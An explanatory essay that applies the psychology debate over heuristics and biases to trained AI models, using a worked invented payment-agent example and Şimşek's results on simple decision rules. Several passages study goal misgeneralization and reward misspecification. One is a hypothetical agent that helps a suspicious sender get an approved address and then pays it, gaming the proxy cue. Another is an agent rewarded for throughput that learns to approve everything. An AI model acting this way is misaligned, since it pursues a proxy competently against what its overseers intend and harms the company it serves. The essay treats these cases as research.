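# When model heuristics are ecologically rational and when they become misgeneralization

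## What a model heuristic is, and what misgeneralization is

A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores some of the available information. A shopper uses one when she picks the brand she recognises without comparing prices or ingredients. Trained AI models often behave similarly. A network trained on millions of examples may decide most cases by one easily found feature of the input and give little weight to what its designers care about. The rule does no harm, and may even help, as long as that feature accompanies the right answer. When it no longer does, the model makes mistakes, and a model that acts in the world may competently carry out the wrong task. A model misgeneralizes when what it learned in training does not carry over to new cases as its designers intended. Much of the vocabulary for telling a good shortcut from a bad one comes from psychology, where researchers have disputed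 since the 1990s whether people's simple rules are errors or adaptations.

### Cues and simple rules

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested how well simple rules can infer which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The population is the criterion, which is the unobserved quantity or correct answer that someone is trying to infer. A cue is an observable feature that carries information about the criterion. One of the paper's nine cues was whether the city has a soccer team in the top league.

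Germany had 83 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which makes 3,403 pairs. Among the pairs in which one city had a team and the other did not, the city with the team was the larger in 87%. That figure is the cue's validity: the share of cases in which following the cue gives the right answer, among the cases in which the cue gives an answer. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, write it as

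v = C / (C + W)

where C counts the correct inferences and W the wrong ones. Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither does, stay out of the count.

A cue's discrimination rate is the share of pairs for which it gives an answer. If a share x of N objects has the feature and a share y lacks it, the rate is 2xy / (1 − 1/N). The soccer cue separates 30% of the pairs. Being the national capital has a perfect validity of 1.00, but only one of the 83 cities is the capital, so this cue separates about 2% of the pairs and is nearly useless on its own. A cue's validity also depends on the set of cases it is applied to. The soccer cue's 87% validity will change if small towns are added to the list, or if the cue is used in a country where soccer is less popular.

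Take-the-best is the heuristic that checks cues in order of validity and decides by the first one that distinguishes the options. It has three parts:

- The search rule takes the cues one at a time, the most valid first.
- The stopping rule ends the search at the first cue on which the two options differ.
- The decision rule picks the option which that cue favours, or guesses if no cue separates the two.

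Suppose neither of two cities is the capital, so the first cue does not distinguish them. Both have hosted a major exposition, so the second cue (validity 0.91) does not distinguish them either. Only one has a soccer team, so the search stops there and the heuristic chooses that city, even if the remaining six cues strongly favor the other. The 1996 version had one more step before these, in which a person who has heard of only one of the two cities chooses that one.

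Tallying counts the cues that favour each option and gives every cue equal weight. It can disagree with take-the-best. In one of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's worked cases, take-the-best chooses city a because the most valid cue favours it, but tallying chooses city b because b has three points to a's two.

Both rules have versions for judging a single case. The tallying version needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues cite the historian Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", thirteen true-or-false questions that predict a win for the party in power if at least eight answers favor it. The counterpart of take-the-best is the fast-and-frugal tree, which puts the cues in a fixed order and allows a decision at each one. Hospitals in Michigan have used such a tree to choose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed for patients with symptoms of a heart attack.

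How good each of these rules is depends on the environment where someone uses it. Ecological rationality is the fit between a decision rule and the structure of that environment, judged by how well the rule performs there.

### Heuristics in trained models

When we say that a model uses a heuristic, we mean that its decisions change with one cue but change too little with other information that should matter. This is a claim about the model's behaviour, because nobody writes down the rule inside a neural network the way a psychologist can write down a heuristic as a procedure. The network takes in its whole input and may combine it in any number of ways.

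One example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put versions of the question to seven models whose parameters can be downloaded. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking in every phrasing. When the researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, the preference for walking weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the six models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car shifted preferences towards driving across the range, but they still depended heavily on distance, which should not have affected the answer.

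*BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark of brainteasers for language models, points out that walking is the sensible choice for most nearby destinations. "Near, so walk" therefore probably has high validity across the everyday questions people ask, which could explain where the rule comes from. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise among numbers and practical details. The best of twelve models avoided the error in 54.8% of them. This figure does not estimate everyday reliability, because the researchers kept questions that had fooled a model during construction. When models accepted the premise, the researchers could often elicit the relevant common sense by removing the misleading framing, so the models did not simply lack the knowledge. Newer models have come out since both studies.

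### An invented example: the payment agent

Real models have too many cues to follow by hand. The following case is invented, with round numbers.

A company uses an AI agent to judge whether payment requests are genuine. The agent cannot observe this criterion, but it has three binary cues, each of which points to "genuine" or "fraudulent" on every request.

| Cue | Points to "genuine" when | Validity |
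|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | the request comes from the address on file for the supplier | 0.90 |
| Purchase order | the company's records contain a matching order | 0.80 |
| Writing style | the message reads like the supplier's earlier ones | 0.80 |

Half of all requests are genuine. Paying a fraudster costs the company as much as refusing an honest supplier. Each cue is equally reliable on genuine and fraudulent requests. The address, for example, looks right for 90% of the genuine ones and wrong for 90% of the fraudulent ones. Within each group, the cues are independent, so a familiar address makes a matching purchase order neither more nor less likely.

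Every cue always gives an answer, so a rule that checks the sender's address first and stops at the first answer never uses the other two cues. Tallying goes with the majority of the three cues, but ignores that the address is better than the other two.

### When deployment differs from training

The training distribution is the mix of cases a model learns from, including which kinds occur and how often. The deployment distribution is the mix it encounters in use. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts these shifts into three types, and the payment agent could encounter all of them.

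- Under covariate shift the inputs change but their meaning does not. More requests arrive without a matching purchase order, say, yet a request with given features is as likely as before to be genuine.
- Under label shift the answers change in frequency. Fraud becomes more common, while fraudulent messages look just as they used to.
- Under concept shift the relation between input and answer changes. Fraudsters break into suppliers' mailboxes, and a familiar address no longer means what it did.

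*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that even perfect behaviour on the training cases need not constrain what a model does on cases outside their range. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two versions of a model can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on new cases. Which version training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on the kinds of solution the learning method tends to find.

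Often the two versions differ in the cue they rely on. A core cue is the one the designers intend the model to use. A shortcut cue predicts the answer in training but may not later. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) mentions image classifiers that rely mainly on an object's texture, where people rely on its shape. Texture works for most photographs but may fail for a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks rather like an elephant's. Testing on photographs from the same source as the training ones will not expose the problem, since texture predicts the answer there too.

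How likely a model is to use a shortcut depends on both the cue's predictive power and its availability, meaning how easily the model can extract the cue from its input. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely more on the less predictive of two cues if it is sufficiently available.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a more formal definition that leaves out availability. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part provides information about the answer beyond what the core part provides in training, but not in deployment. The paper uses two classifiers to illustrate how choosing by training score can lead to picking the worse one. The first gets two training points wrong but every later point right. The second uses an irrelevant feature to fit the training points perfectly, then gets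 every later point wrong because that feature's correlation with the answer has reversed.

By this definition, a cue can become a shortcut because of events unrelated to the model. For example, a sender's address is a good cue until fraudsters learn to take over mailboxes.

### Four failures that look alike

Suppose the payment agent refuses an honest supplier who has written from a new address. This is ordinary error, because nothing has changed since training, when checking the address also misclassified one genuine request in ten. Some of this error is irreducible, meaning that no rule could remove it with the cues available, and some may come from the agent having learned a worse rule than the data allowed.

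The next two failures occur only under a distribution shift, and Shah and colleagues produced both in one agent. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards and penalties for its actions. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order it did not know at the start. During training, a partner bot was often present and visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

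First, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a loss of competence, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization.

Then they restored the view and swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steered past the obstacles as well as before, but it followed its new partner into one penalty after another, even though its inputs included its past reward. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though training rewarded the intended goal correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts another well-known case, in which an agent in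 the video game CoinRun was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to head for the end of the level.

In an office version, a payment agent might receive a suspicious request, help the sender get onto the list of approved addresses, and then pay. The agent uses its skills to produce the cue, an approved address, whereas a confused agent would at worst have done nothing useful.

"Goal" here describes behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, an agent has a goal if its actions make sense as a way of achieving one thing and not another, whether or not it represents that goal internally or wants anything. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could have done the intended task in the new setting. Their test for this, which they call provisional, treats a capability as present if a little further tuning would bring it out. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential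 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization more loosely, as coherent pursuit of a goal that earned high reward in training but does not in the new setting. The stricter definition seems preferable for diagnosis, because an agent that cannot do the intended task needs a different repair from one that can but does something else.

The remaining failure is a wrongly specified reward, which can occur without any shift. If the company rewards its agent for the number of requests it clears per hour, and the agent learns to approve everything, then it has learned what the company taught it. Shah and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, what their scoring rule rewards, and what the agent's behaviour turns out to serve. A misspecified reward is a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the last two. An agent can have both problems at once.

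Behaviour alone may not show which gap is responsible. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training questions were mostly innocent, so "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" earned the same ratings. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. The two goals lead to different answers only when an informative answer would do harm, and Shah and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right without knowing how raters scored such cases in training.

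### Five questions about one rule

Suppose the payment agent turns out to follow the sender's address and nothing else. That could be a sensible economy or a fraud waiting to happen. Deciding which takes five questions, in this order:

1. Error by what standard? The agent ignores two informative cues, which is a fault only if good judgment means using everything available.
2. In what environment? The validities of the cues, and the way they overlap, determine how much the ignored ones could have added.
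3. Relying on which cue? The agent's decisions may match the address for some other reason, and its reliance may be greater than the training data justify.
4. Facing what change? A cue that is right nine times in ten today may be right far less often once fraudsters adapt.
5. With what consequences for the agent's goals? An agent that misjudges a request makes one mistake, while an agent that works to obtain the right-looking address can go on making them competently.

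## Choosing the standard of error: heuristics-and-biases against ecological rationality

Whether the payment agent is wrong to ignore two of its cues depends on the standard we use. We could compare it with a more accurate rule, a law of probability or the designers' instructions, and we might reach a different conclusion with each. Psychologists had the same difficulty when they began to evaluate the shortcuts that people use.

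Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) described three such shortcuts. People who judge by representativeness decide how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much that person resembles a typical member. People who judge by availability estimate how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. This sense of availability differs from the availability of a cue to a model. People who anchor start from a number they have just seen and adjust it, usually too little. Tversky and Kahneman thought these heuristics economical and usually effective, but prone to systematic and predictable errors. Psychologists call the research programme that followed "heuristics and biases".

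Tversky and Kahneman's article compares these errors with misjudgments of distance. Distant objects look blurred, so sharpness is a useful cue to distance, but people who rely on it often overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good. Nobody disputes that these are errors, because the distances can be measured. Much of the later dispute is about what standard to use for judgments of the probability of a single event, which can't be checked this way.

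### The Linda problem

The best-known experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared about discrimination and social justice and went on antinuclear demonstrations. Participants then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

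Of 142 participants, 85% chose the second. This breaks the conjunction rule of probability theory,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

which holds because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was representativeness: Linda sounds like a feminist and does not sound like a bank teller, so the description that mentions feminism fits her better.

Researchers have tried many other wordings. In one that Rapaport (2007), in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, reproduces, participants rank eight statements about Linda, with the two critical ones in sixth and eighth place. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, collected results from Tversky and Kahneman and from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler:

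| Question | Researchers | Participants | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | Tversky and Kahneman | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each | Tversky and Kahneman | 119 | 82% |
| The same, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | Tversky and Kahneman | 75 | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | Tversky and Kahneman | 60 | 56% |
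| Rank by probability | Fiedler | 44 and 23 | 91% and 83% |
| How many out of 100 such people? | Fiedler | 44 | 22% |
| The same, with other totals | Fiedler | 23 | 17% |

Some participants probably misread the question. They may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean "plausible". The added "whether or not" clause rules out the first misreading, and violations fell from 82% to 57%. The bet avoids the word "probable", and 56% still chose the conjunction. Misreading therefore seems to explain a good part of the effect, but how much is unclear because no version in the table removes both ambiguities.

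*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that significantly fewer people broke the conjunction rule when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly. It also reports that the share fell sharply when people could consult others, especially when groups grew from two to three.

### Contested norms and frequency formats

The large drop in the table comes from asking "how many?" instead of "how probable?". Gigerenzer used this result in a broader argument against calling such answers errors.

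Part of the criticism concerned the standard for judging answers. For a frequentist, a probability is the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. A single case such as Linda's has no probability in this sense, so no answer about her can violate probability theory. Gigerenzer acknowledged that choosing the conjunction violates Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But he objected that psychologists had presented one contested school of statistics as the only standard.

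He also argued that people do much better when the question is about frequencies. In one experiment, 80 people answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Their average confidence was 67%, but only 52% of the answers were right, a gap that psychologists usually call overconfidence. After each set of 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right. These estimates averaged 52%, and the true figure was 53%.

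A medical question shows how the norm and the wording interact. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, if you know nothing about their symptoms? If p is the share of tested people who have the disease, and the test catches every case, the answer is

p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

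With p = 0.001 this is about 2%. Only 18% of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School gave that answer, and almost half said 95%. When the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem as counts of people in a random sample, 76% of Stanford undergraduates got it right. When participants also marked the cases on a grid of 100 squares, 23 of 25 got it right.

Gigerenzer pointed out that 95% is roughly what the formula gives for p = 0.5, and that patients are seldom a random sample of the population, because they see a doctor when they feel ill. This is a weak defence of the 95% answer, since the question told people to assume they knew nothing about symptoms. It is a better defence of the habit behind the answer, since a doctor who has learned from sick patients would be right to expect more disease among them than in the general population. But the same habit would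 lead to many false alarms in a mass screening programme.

### The 1996 exchange

Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, published in *Psychological Review* in 1996. They accused him of claiming that the illusions disappear when questions are asked in terms of frequencies, and argued that frequency judgments also show large, systematic biases. They also thought frequentism far too restrictive, since many of people's most important decisions concern events that happen only once.

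Some of their evidence came from an experiment in their 1983 article. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was about 13. Another group did the same for seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and the median was about 5. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place, so the second estimate should have been at least as large as the first.

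Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objected that nobody contradicts themselves if the two estimates come from different people, or from the same people at different times. That is right if the standard is consistency within one person. But the two medians cannot both be accurate, so at least one group was wrong by the standard of accuracy.

He agreed that frequency judgments can fail. He wrote that he and his colleagues had tested models that predict when they do, and accused Kahneman and Tversky of ignoring these models. He also granted that they had been the first to show the frequency effect for conjunctions, though not for overconfidence or base rates. Kahneman and Tversky readily claimed that discovery, so by this point both sides agreed that frequency wording matters but does not eliminate every error.

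Gigerenzer's other charge was that the heuristics were too vague to explain anything. A researcher can attribute neglect of base rates to representativeness and overweighting of them to anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness needs no prior definition because experimenters can measure it. That seems a fair answer for the Linda problem, where one group's ratings of how typical each description is can predict another group's choices. But it leaves open when people will judge by typicality. Someone who reports that a language model "uses a heuristic" faces the same objection unless they name the cue and the conditions under which the model follows it.

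The charge of narrow norms is harder to settle. Kahneman and Tversky called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism", taking him to think that no standard applied to judgments about single cases. Vranas asked Gigerenzer about his position, and *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (Vranas, 2000) reports a milder view, that such standards may exist but psychologists had assumed them without argument. Vranas then gave some arguments for such standards, one of which can be illustrated with the Linda problem.

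Suppose a man will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Linda is a feminist bank teller. He will also sell, for 20 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if she is a bank teller of any kind. A trader who makes both deals with him gains 10 cents up front. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two payouts cancel. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the trader collects another dollar. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. The man loses money in every case. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and it works against anyone willing to bet on degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

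Gigerenzer replied to Vranas that a norm must be justified for the particular problem. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) adds an empirical argument. He and his colleagues searched more than a thousand articles on inconsistent judgments and found no sign that inconsistency made people poorer, sicker or shorter-lived. This is a reason to doubt that incoherence ruins many people, but it would be stronger if the studies had set out to measure such harms. It is also less reassuring for AI models, since an adversary can put thousands of questions to a model to find a pair of inconsistent answers to exploit.

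### How much the two sides disagree

Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002), argue that most of the conflict is rhetorical. They accept the heuristics-and-biases programme's claim that people get many probability problems wrong, often because they use heuristics. They also accept the claim, made by Gigerenzer and the evolutionary psychologists, that people get many such problems right because evolution equipped them to handle information in certain forms. These claims are compatible, and Gigerenzer's side even relies on the first, because frequency formats can't improve people's reasoning unless it was flawed to begin with.

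The three philosophers also separate the standards that the two camps had been mixing up. The first is whether an answer, or the mental mechanism that produced it, follows the rules of logic and probability. The second is how accurate the mechanism is, either on the information it evolved to handle (which they call its proper domain) or on the information it now handles (its actual domain). The third is whether the mechanism is as good as possible given its limits. They find that the camps don't really disagree about how rational people are under any of these standards.

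Samuels and colleagues say the camps still disagree on whether the test problems have a single correct answer, whether "representativeness" explains anything, and whether single events have probabilities. They think the last point is a problem for Gigerenzer, because if a question about Linda's probability were meaningless, people should be baffled by it, but most confidently give the same answer.

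In his 2024 reflection, Gigerenzer rejects the proposed reconciliation, writing that the dispute was always about what the standard should be, not how often people meet it. Hortal (2025), in *Rationality wars*, likewise thinks that the philosophers underestimated the depth of the disagreement. In his view, what counts as an error depends on the framework, and neither camp's framework suits every purpose. He also notes that Kahneman came to think coherence was too demanding a test and moved towards a looser idea of reasonableness.

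Samuels and colleagues seem right that the two sides hardly differ over the experimental results. Gigerenzer is right that the results do not determine which standard of error to use, although Samuels and colleagues come close to admitting this in their own list of remaining disagreements. Hortal's pluralism describes the situation well but is of limited help to a company that must pick a standard to decide whether to release a model.

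*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is a more practical attempt at common ground. Kahneman wrote it with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how experienced fire commanders make quick decisions. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and good feedback. Firefighting can meet both conditions. Picking individual stocks fails the first, however long someone has practised. A person's confidence in their intuition is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

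Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who felt patients' tongues to diagnose typhoid early. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Feedback could mislead a payment agent in a milder way. If the agent refuses a genuine request and nobody complains, the refusal will be recorded as a fraud stopped.

### Three standards for a model

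The proper and actual domains correspond roughly to a model's training and deployment distributions. Designers add something that evolution lacks, namely an intention. That gives three standards for judging a model's rule:

- The training standard compares it with the best rule for the training distribution, given the same cues.
- The deployment standard compares it with the best rule for the cases it will meet in use.
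- The design standard compares it with the rule its designers intended, whether or not that rule is the most accurate.

The payment agent can show how they differ. Suppose its designers meant it to pay if the company's records contain a matching purchase order and to refuse otherwise. It was trained on correct decisions, but it learned to follow the majority of its three cues instead.

In training, the majority is right whenever at least two of the three cues are. All three are right in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 57.6% of cases, the address and exactly one other cue in 28.8%, and only the two weaker cues in 6.4%, for a total of 92.8%. No rule using these cues can do better, because when the two weaker cues both disagree with the address, the odds are 16 to 9 that they are right.

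Then fraudsters break into suppliers' mailboxes. They write from the address on file and copy the style of earlier messages, so both cues now look as good on fraudulent requests as on genuine ones. They cannot create purchase orders, and half of all requests are still genuine. The majority rule still approves 92.8% of genuine requests but now stops only 22.8% of the frauds, so it is right 57.8% of the time.

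| Rule | Right in training | Right in deployment | The designers' rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three cues | 92.8% | 57.8% | no |
| Sender's address only | 90.0% | 50.0% | no |
| Purchase order only | 80.0% | 80.0% | yes |

The majority rule fully meets the training standard and fails the other two. It is a good adaptation to the training data but a bias in deployment, so calling it either one is unclear without naming the standard. The training process did not malfunction. An agent that followed the designers' rule would have scored 12.8 points lower in training, so training on correct decisions favoured a different rule from the start.

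In this example, the best rule for deployment is also the one the designers wanted, but only because the fraudsters could not forge purchase orders. If the fraudsters had planted false orders in the records and left the mailboxes alone, the designers' own rule would have let the fraud through. The designers would then have to decide whether they wanted the model to follow their rule or to reduce losses.

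The standards also differ in how easy they are to apply. Gigerenzer argues that people can calculate the best course of action only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a "small world", where every possible outcome is known in advance. A training distribution is close to a small world, because engineers can draw as many cases from it as they like and measure how well any rule does. Deployment often is not. For example, nobody can list every trick that fraudsters will think of. In practice, applying the deployment standard means comparing rules across several plausible futures, and the answer may depend on which futures the evaluator includes.

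### Which standard do studies of biased language models use?

Researchers have given language models many of the tests that Tversky and Kahneman devised for people. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 the Linda problem, and it chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do. They judged the answer by the conjunction rule, so all the old objections about wording apply. Binz and Schulz also raised a new objection themselves. The problem had probably appeared in GPT-3's training data, so the model could have been repeating familiar text.

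A language model first learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. A model that reproduces a common human error where people make it therefore does well by the standard of this training, but it fails by the standard of its designers, who want correct answers and usually train it further to get them.

A more recent benchmark mixes several standards. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic, reproducible departure from a correct answer that one can compute. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, three models from 2024, so the figures describe older systems. What they scored varied by type of bias:

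| Type | What counted as bias | Result for the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | the answer moves when the question includes a trigger, such as an anchoring number | average shift of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points |
| Information processing | the choice depends on the order of the options | 30% to 66% of choices |
| Social | an ambiguous question about people gets an answer other than "cannot be determined" | 83.3% to 90.6% answered correctly |
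| Response | the model picks the first option of an opinion question more often than chance | 77.1% to 79.0%, against 36.8% by chance |

Only some of these scores measure distance from a correct answer. For judgment, Huang and colleagues compare the model with its own answer to the same question without the trigger, so a model can look unbiased while being badly wrong both times, or look biased because the trigger moved it closer to the truth. This tests consistency, the kind of norm that Gigerenzer objects to. An ecological critic would ask where the anchoring number came from. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a figure is above or below 80% often has a reason for mentioning 80, so moving towards it can be sensible. If the experimenter picked the number at random, it carries no information and the shift is an error by either school's standard.

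The critic should find it easier to show that order effects are errors. People may well put the best item first when they write a list, so position could be a valid cue in the training text. But when a company shuffles two products before asking a model to compare them, position is unrelated to quality. A preference that flips with the order is then a mistake by the deployment standard and surely by the design standard, even if the habit was useful in training.

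In the social questions, the description leaves open which person did what, so "cannot be determined" is the right answer to the question as written. Even if a model had to guess, and guessing from group statistics made it right slightly more often, many designers would still forbid it to judge individuals that way. The design standard can overrule accuracy here, and an ecological critic who looked only at the success rate would miss why the designers object.

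Attempts to correct a bias also depend on a standard. For experiments on the models' internal workings, Huang and colleagues wrote paired instructions, one encouraging a shortcut and the other warning against it. The warning for judgment tasks states that earlier examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance. But the biases in this group include base-rate neglect, and a base rate summarizes earlier cases. A model that took the warning literally could ignore the information a Bayesian would want it to use. Whether the warning is good advice depends on how well past cases predict new ones in the environment where the model works.

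The car-wash question is a cleaner test than most of these. Li and colleagues could mark "walk" as wrong without relying on a contested theory of probability, because a car wash is no use without the car. The norm comes from the content of the problem, as Gigerenzer thinks it should, and the answer fails by both the deployment and design standards. He might still object to judging a rule by trick questions like those of Wu and colleagues. A rule that fails on nearly all of them may still be the best one available for someone who seldom meets a trick question, but one has to measure the environment to find out.

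## Environments in which one cue decides as well as many

A payment agent that follows one cue and ignores two others may or may not lose accuracy, depending on how much weight each cue deserves and how often the two weaker cues both contradict the strongest one. In practice, people estimate the weights from data, and errors in those estimates can change which rule predicts best. If we assume the weights are exactly right, only the structure of the environment matters, and we can work out when one cue is enough.

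### The linear decision rule

The usual benchmark for a simple rule is a weighted sum of all the cues. Someone who wants to know which of two houses will bring the higher return could estimate each return as

ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where the x's are cues such as age and lot size, and the w's are their weights. The choice between houses A and B then depends only on the difference between the two estimates:

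ŷ(A) − ŷ(B) = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₖΔxₖ

Here Δx₁ is A's value on the first cue minus B's, and likewise for the other cues. The linear decision rule chooses A if this sum is positive and B if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. The constant w₀ cancels. The scale of the weights doesn't matter either, since weights of 0.2 and 0.1 lead to the same choices as weights of 2 and 1.

Choosing between options with a linear rule takes less information than the full equation contains. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) describes three structures in which a simpler rule makes the same choices as the linear rule. Below, every cue is coded so that a higher value favours the option, which makes all the weights positive. The "one-cue rule" checks the cues from largest weight to smallest and decides by the first one on which the options differ. It is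 the same as take-the-best when weight and validity rank the cues in the same order, which may not happen if the cues overlap.

### Dominance and cumulative dominance

Option A dominates option B if at least one cue favours A and none favours B. Every term in the sum is then zero or positive, so A wins whatever the sizes of the weights. To recognise dominance, we need to know only which way each cue points (the sign of its weight). Tallying chooses the dominant option, and so does the one-cue rule, whatever order it checks the cues in.

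Cumulative dominance also requires the order of the weights. Şimşek's example compares two piles of US coins:

| Coin | Pile A | Pile B | Running total, A | Running total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Fifty cents | 4 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Ten cents | 2 | 1 | 12 | 9 |

Pile A does not dominate pile B, because B has more fifty-cent coins. But if we keep a running count of the coins in each pile, starting with the most valuable type, A is ahead at every step. Someone who knew only that dollars are worth more than fifty-cent coins, and that fifty-cent coins are worth more than ten-cent coins, could conclude that A is worth more.

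To see why, rewrite the sum for three cues:

w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + w₃Δx₃ = (w₁ − w₂)Δx₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δx₁ + Δx₂) + w₃(Δx₁ + Δx₂ + Δx₃)

If the weights decrease from left to right, then w₁ − w₂, w₂ − w₃ and w₃ are all positive. The sum must therefore be positive if no running total favours B and at least one favours A. For the coins, A's lead is 3, then 2, then 3, which gives 0.50 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = $2.60, the difference between $8.20 and $5.60.

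Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, point out that people often know only how attributes rank in importance. A hiring committee, for example, may agree on the ranking of three qualities but not on how much more one matters than another. Suppose one candidate has the first and third qualities and another has the second and third. The first candidate cumulatively dominates the second candidate, so no member who accepts the ranking has a reason to prefer the second candidate.

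The one-cue rule always chooses the cumulatively dominant option, because the first cue on which the options differ creates the first lead in the running totals. Tallying never chooses the other option, but it can produce a tie, as it would with these two candidates.

### Noncompensatory weights

Dominance and cumulative dominance are properties of a particular pair of options, while noncompensatory weights are a property of the whole environment. Weights are noncompensatory when each one exceeds the sum of all smaller ones. Şimşek gives the example 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, where 1 exceeds the sum of the last three weights (0.875) and 0.5 exceeds the sum of the last two (0.375).

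If the cues are binary, the one-cue rule then makes the same choice as the linear rule on every pair. The proof is short:

1. Each difference Δx is +1, 0 or −1, because each cue takes only the values 0 and 1.
2. Cues on which the options agree contribute nothing, so the first contribution comes from the first cue that distinguishes them. Suppose it favours A and has weight w.
3. The remaining cues can do most damage to A if every one of them favours B. They then subtract the sum of their weights.
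4. That sum is smaller than w, so the total stays positive and A wins.

The proof fails for cues with more than two values. Coin values of 100, 50 and 10 cents are noncompensatory, since 100 is more than 50 + 10 and 50 is more than 10, but three fifty-cent coins are worth more than one dollar.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) state as a theorem in *One-Reason Decision Making* that take-the-best performs exactly as well as a linear model whose weights are noncompensatory and decrease in the order in which take-the-best checks its cues. No linear rule can beat take-the-best in an environment with such weights. They found noncompensatory weights in 4 of 20 real environments.

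The three structures need progressively more knowledge of the weights:

| Structure | What we must know about the weights | Simple rules that match the linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | signs | tallying; checking cues in any order |
| Cumulative dominance | signs and order | the one-cue rule; tallying, apart from some ties |
| Noncompensatory weights, with binary cues | signs, order, and whether each weight exceeds the sum of those below it | the one-cue rule |

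Using more cues can even be the mistake. In the car-wash question, the need to bring the car should have outweighed the short distance, but for most of the models it did not.

### How common the structures are

Şimşek looked for these structures in 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, economics, ecology and sport. The datasets had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. Şimşek analyzed each dataset twice, once with its original numbers and once with the numeric cues split at the median into high and low.

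The linear rule was a strong baseline. Şimşek fitted it by regression with a penalty on large weights, chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, and excluded the objects being compared from the fitting. The penalty improved accuracy in most datasets, by up to 19%. On average, the rule was right on 79% of pairs with the original cues and 74% with binary ones.

| | Original cues: mean (minimum) | Binary cues: mean (minimum) |
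|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance | 25% (0%) | 51% (7%) |
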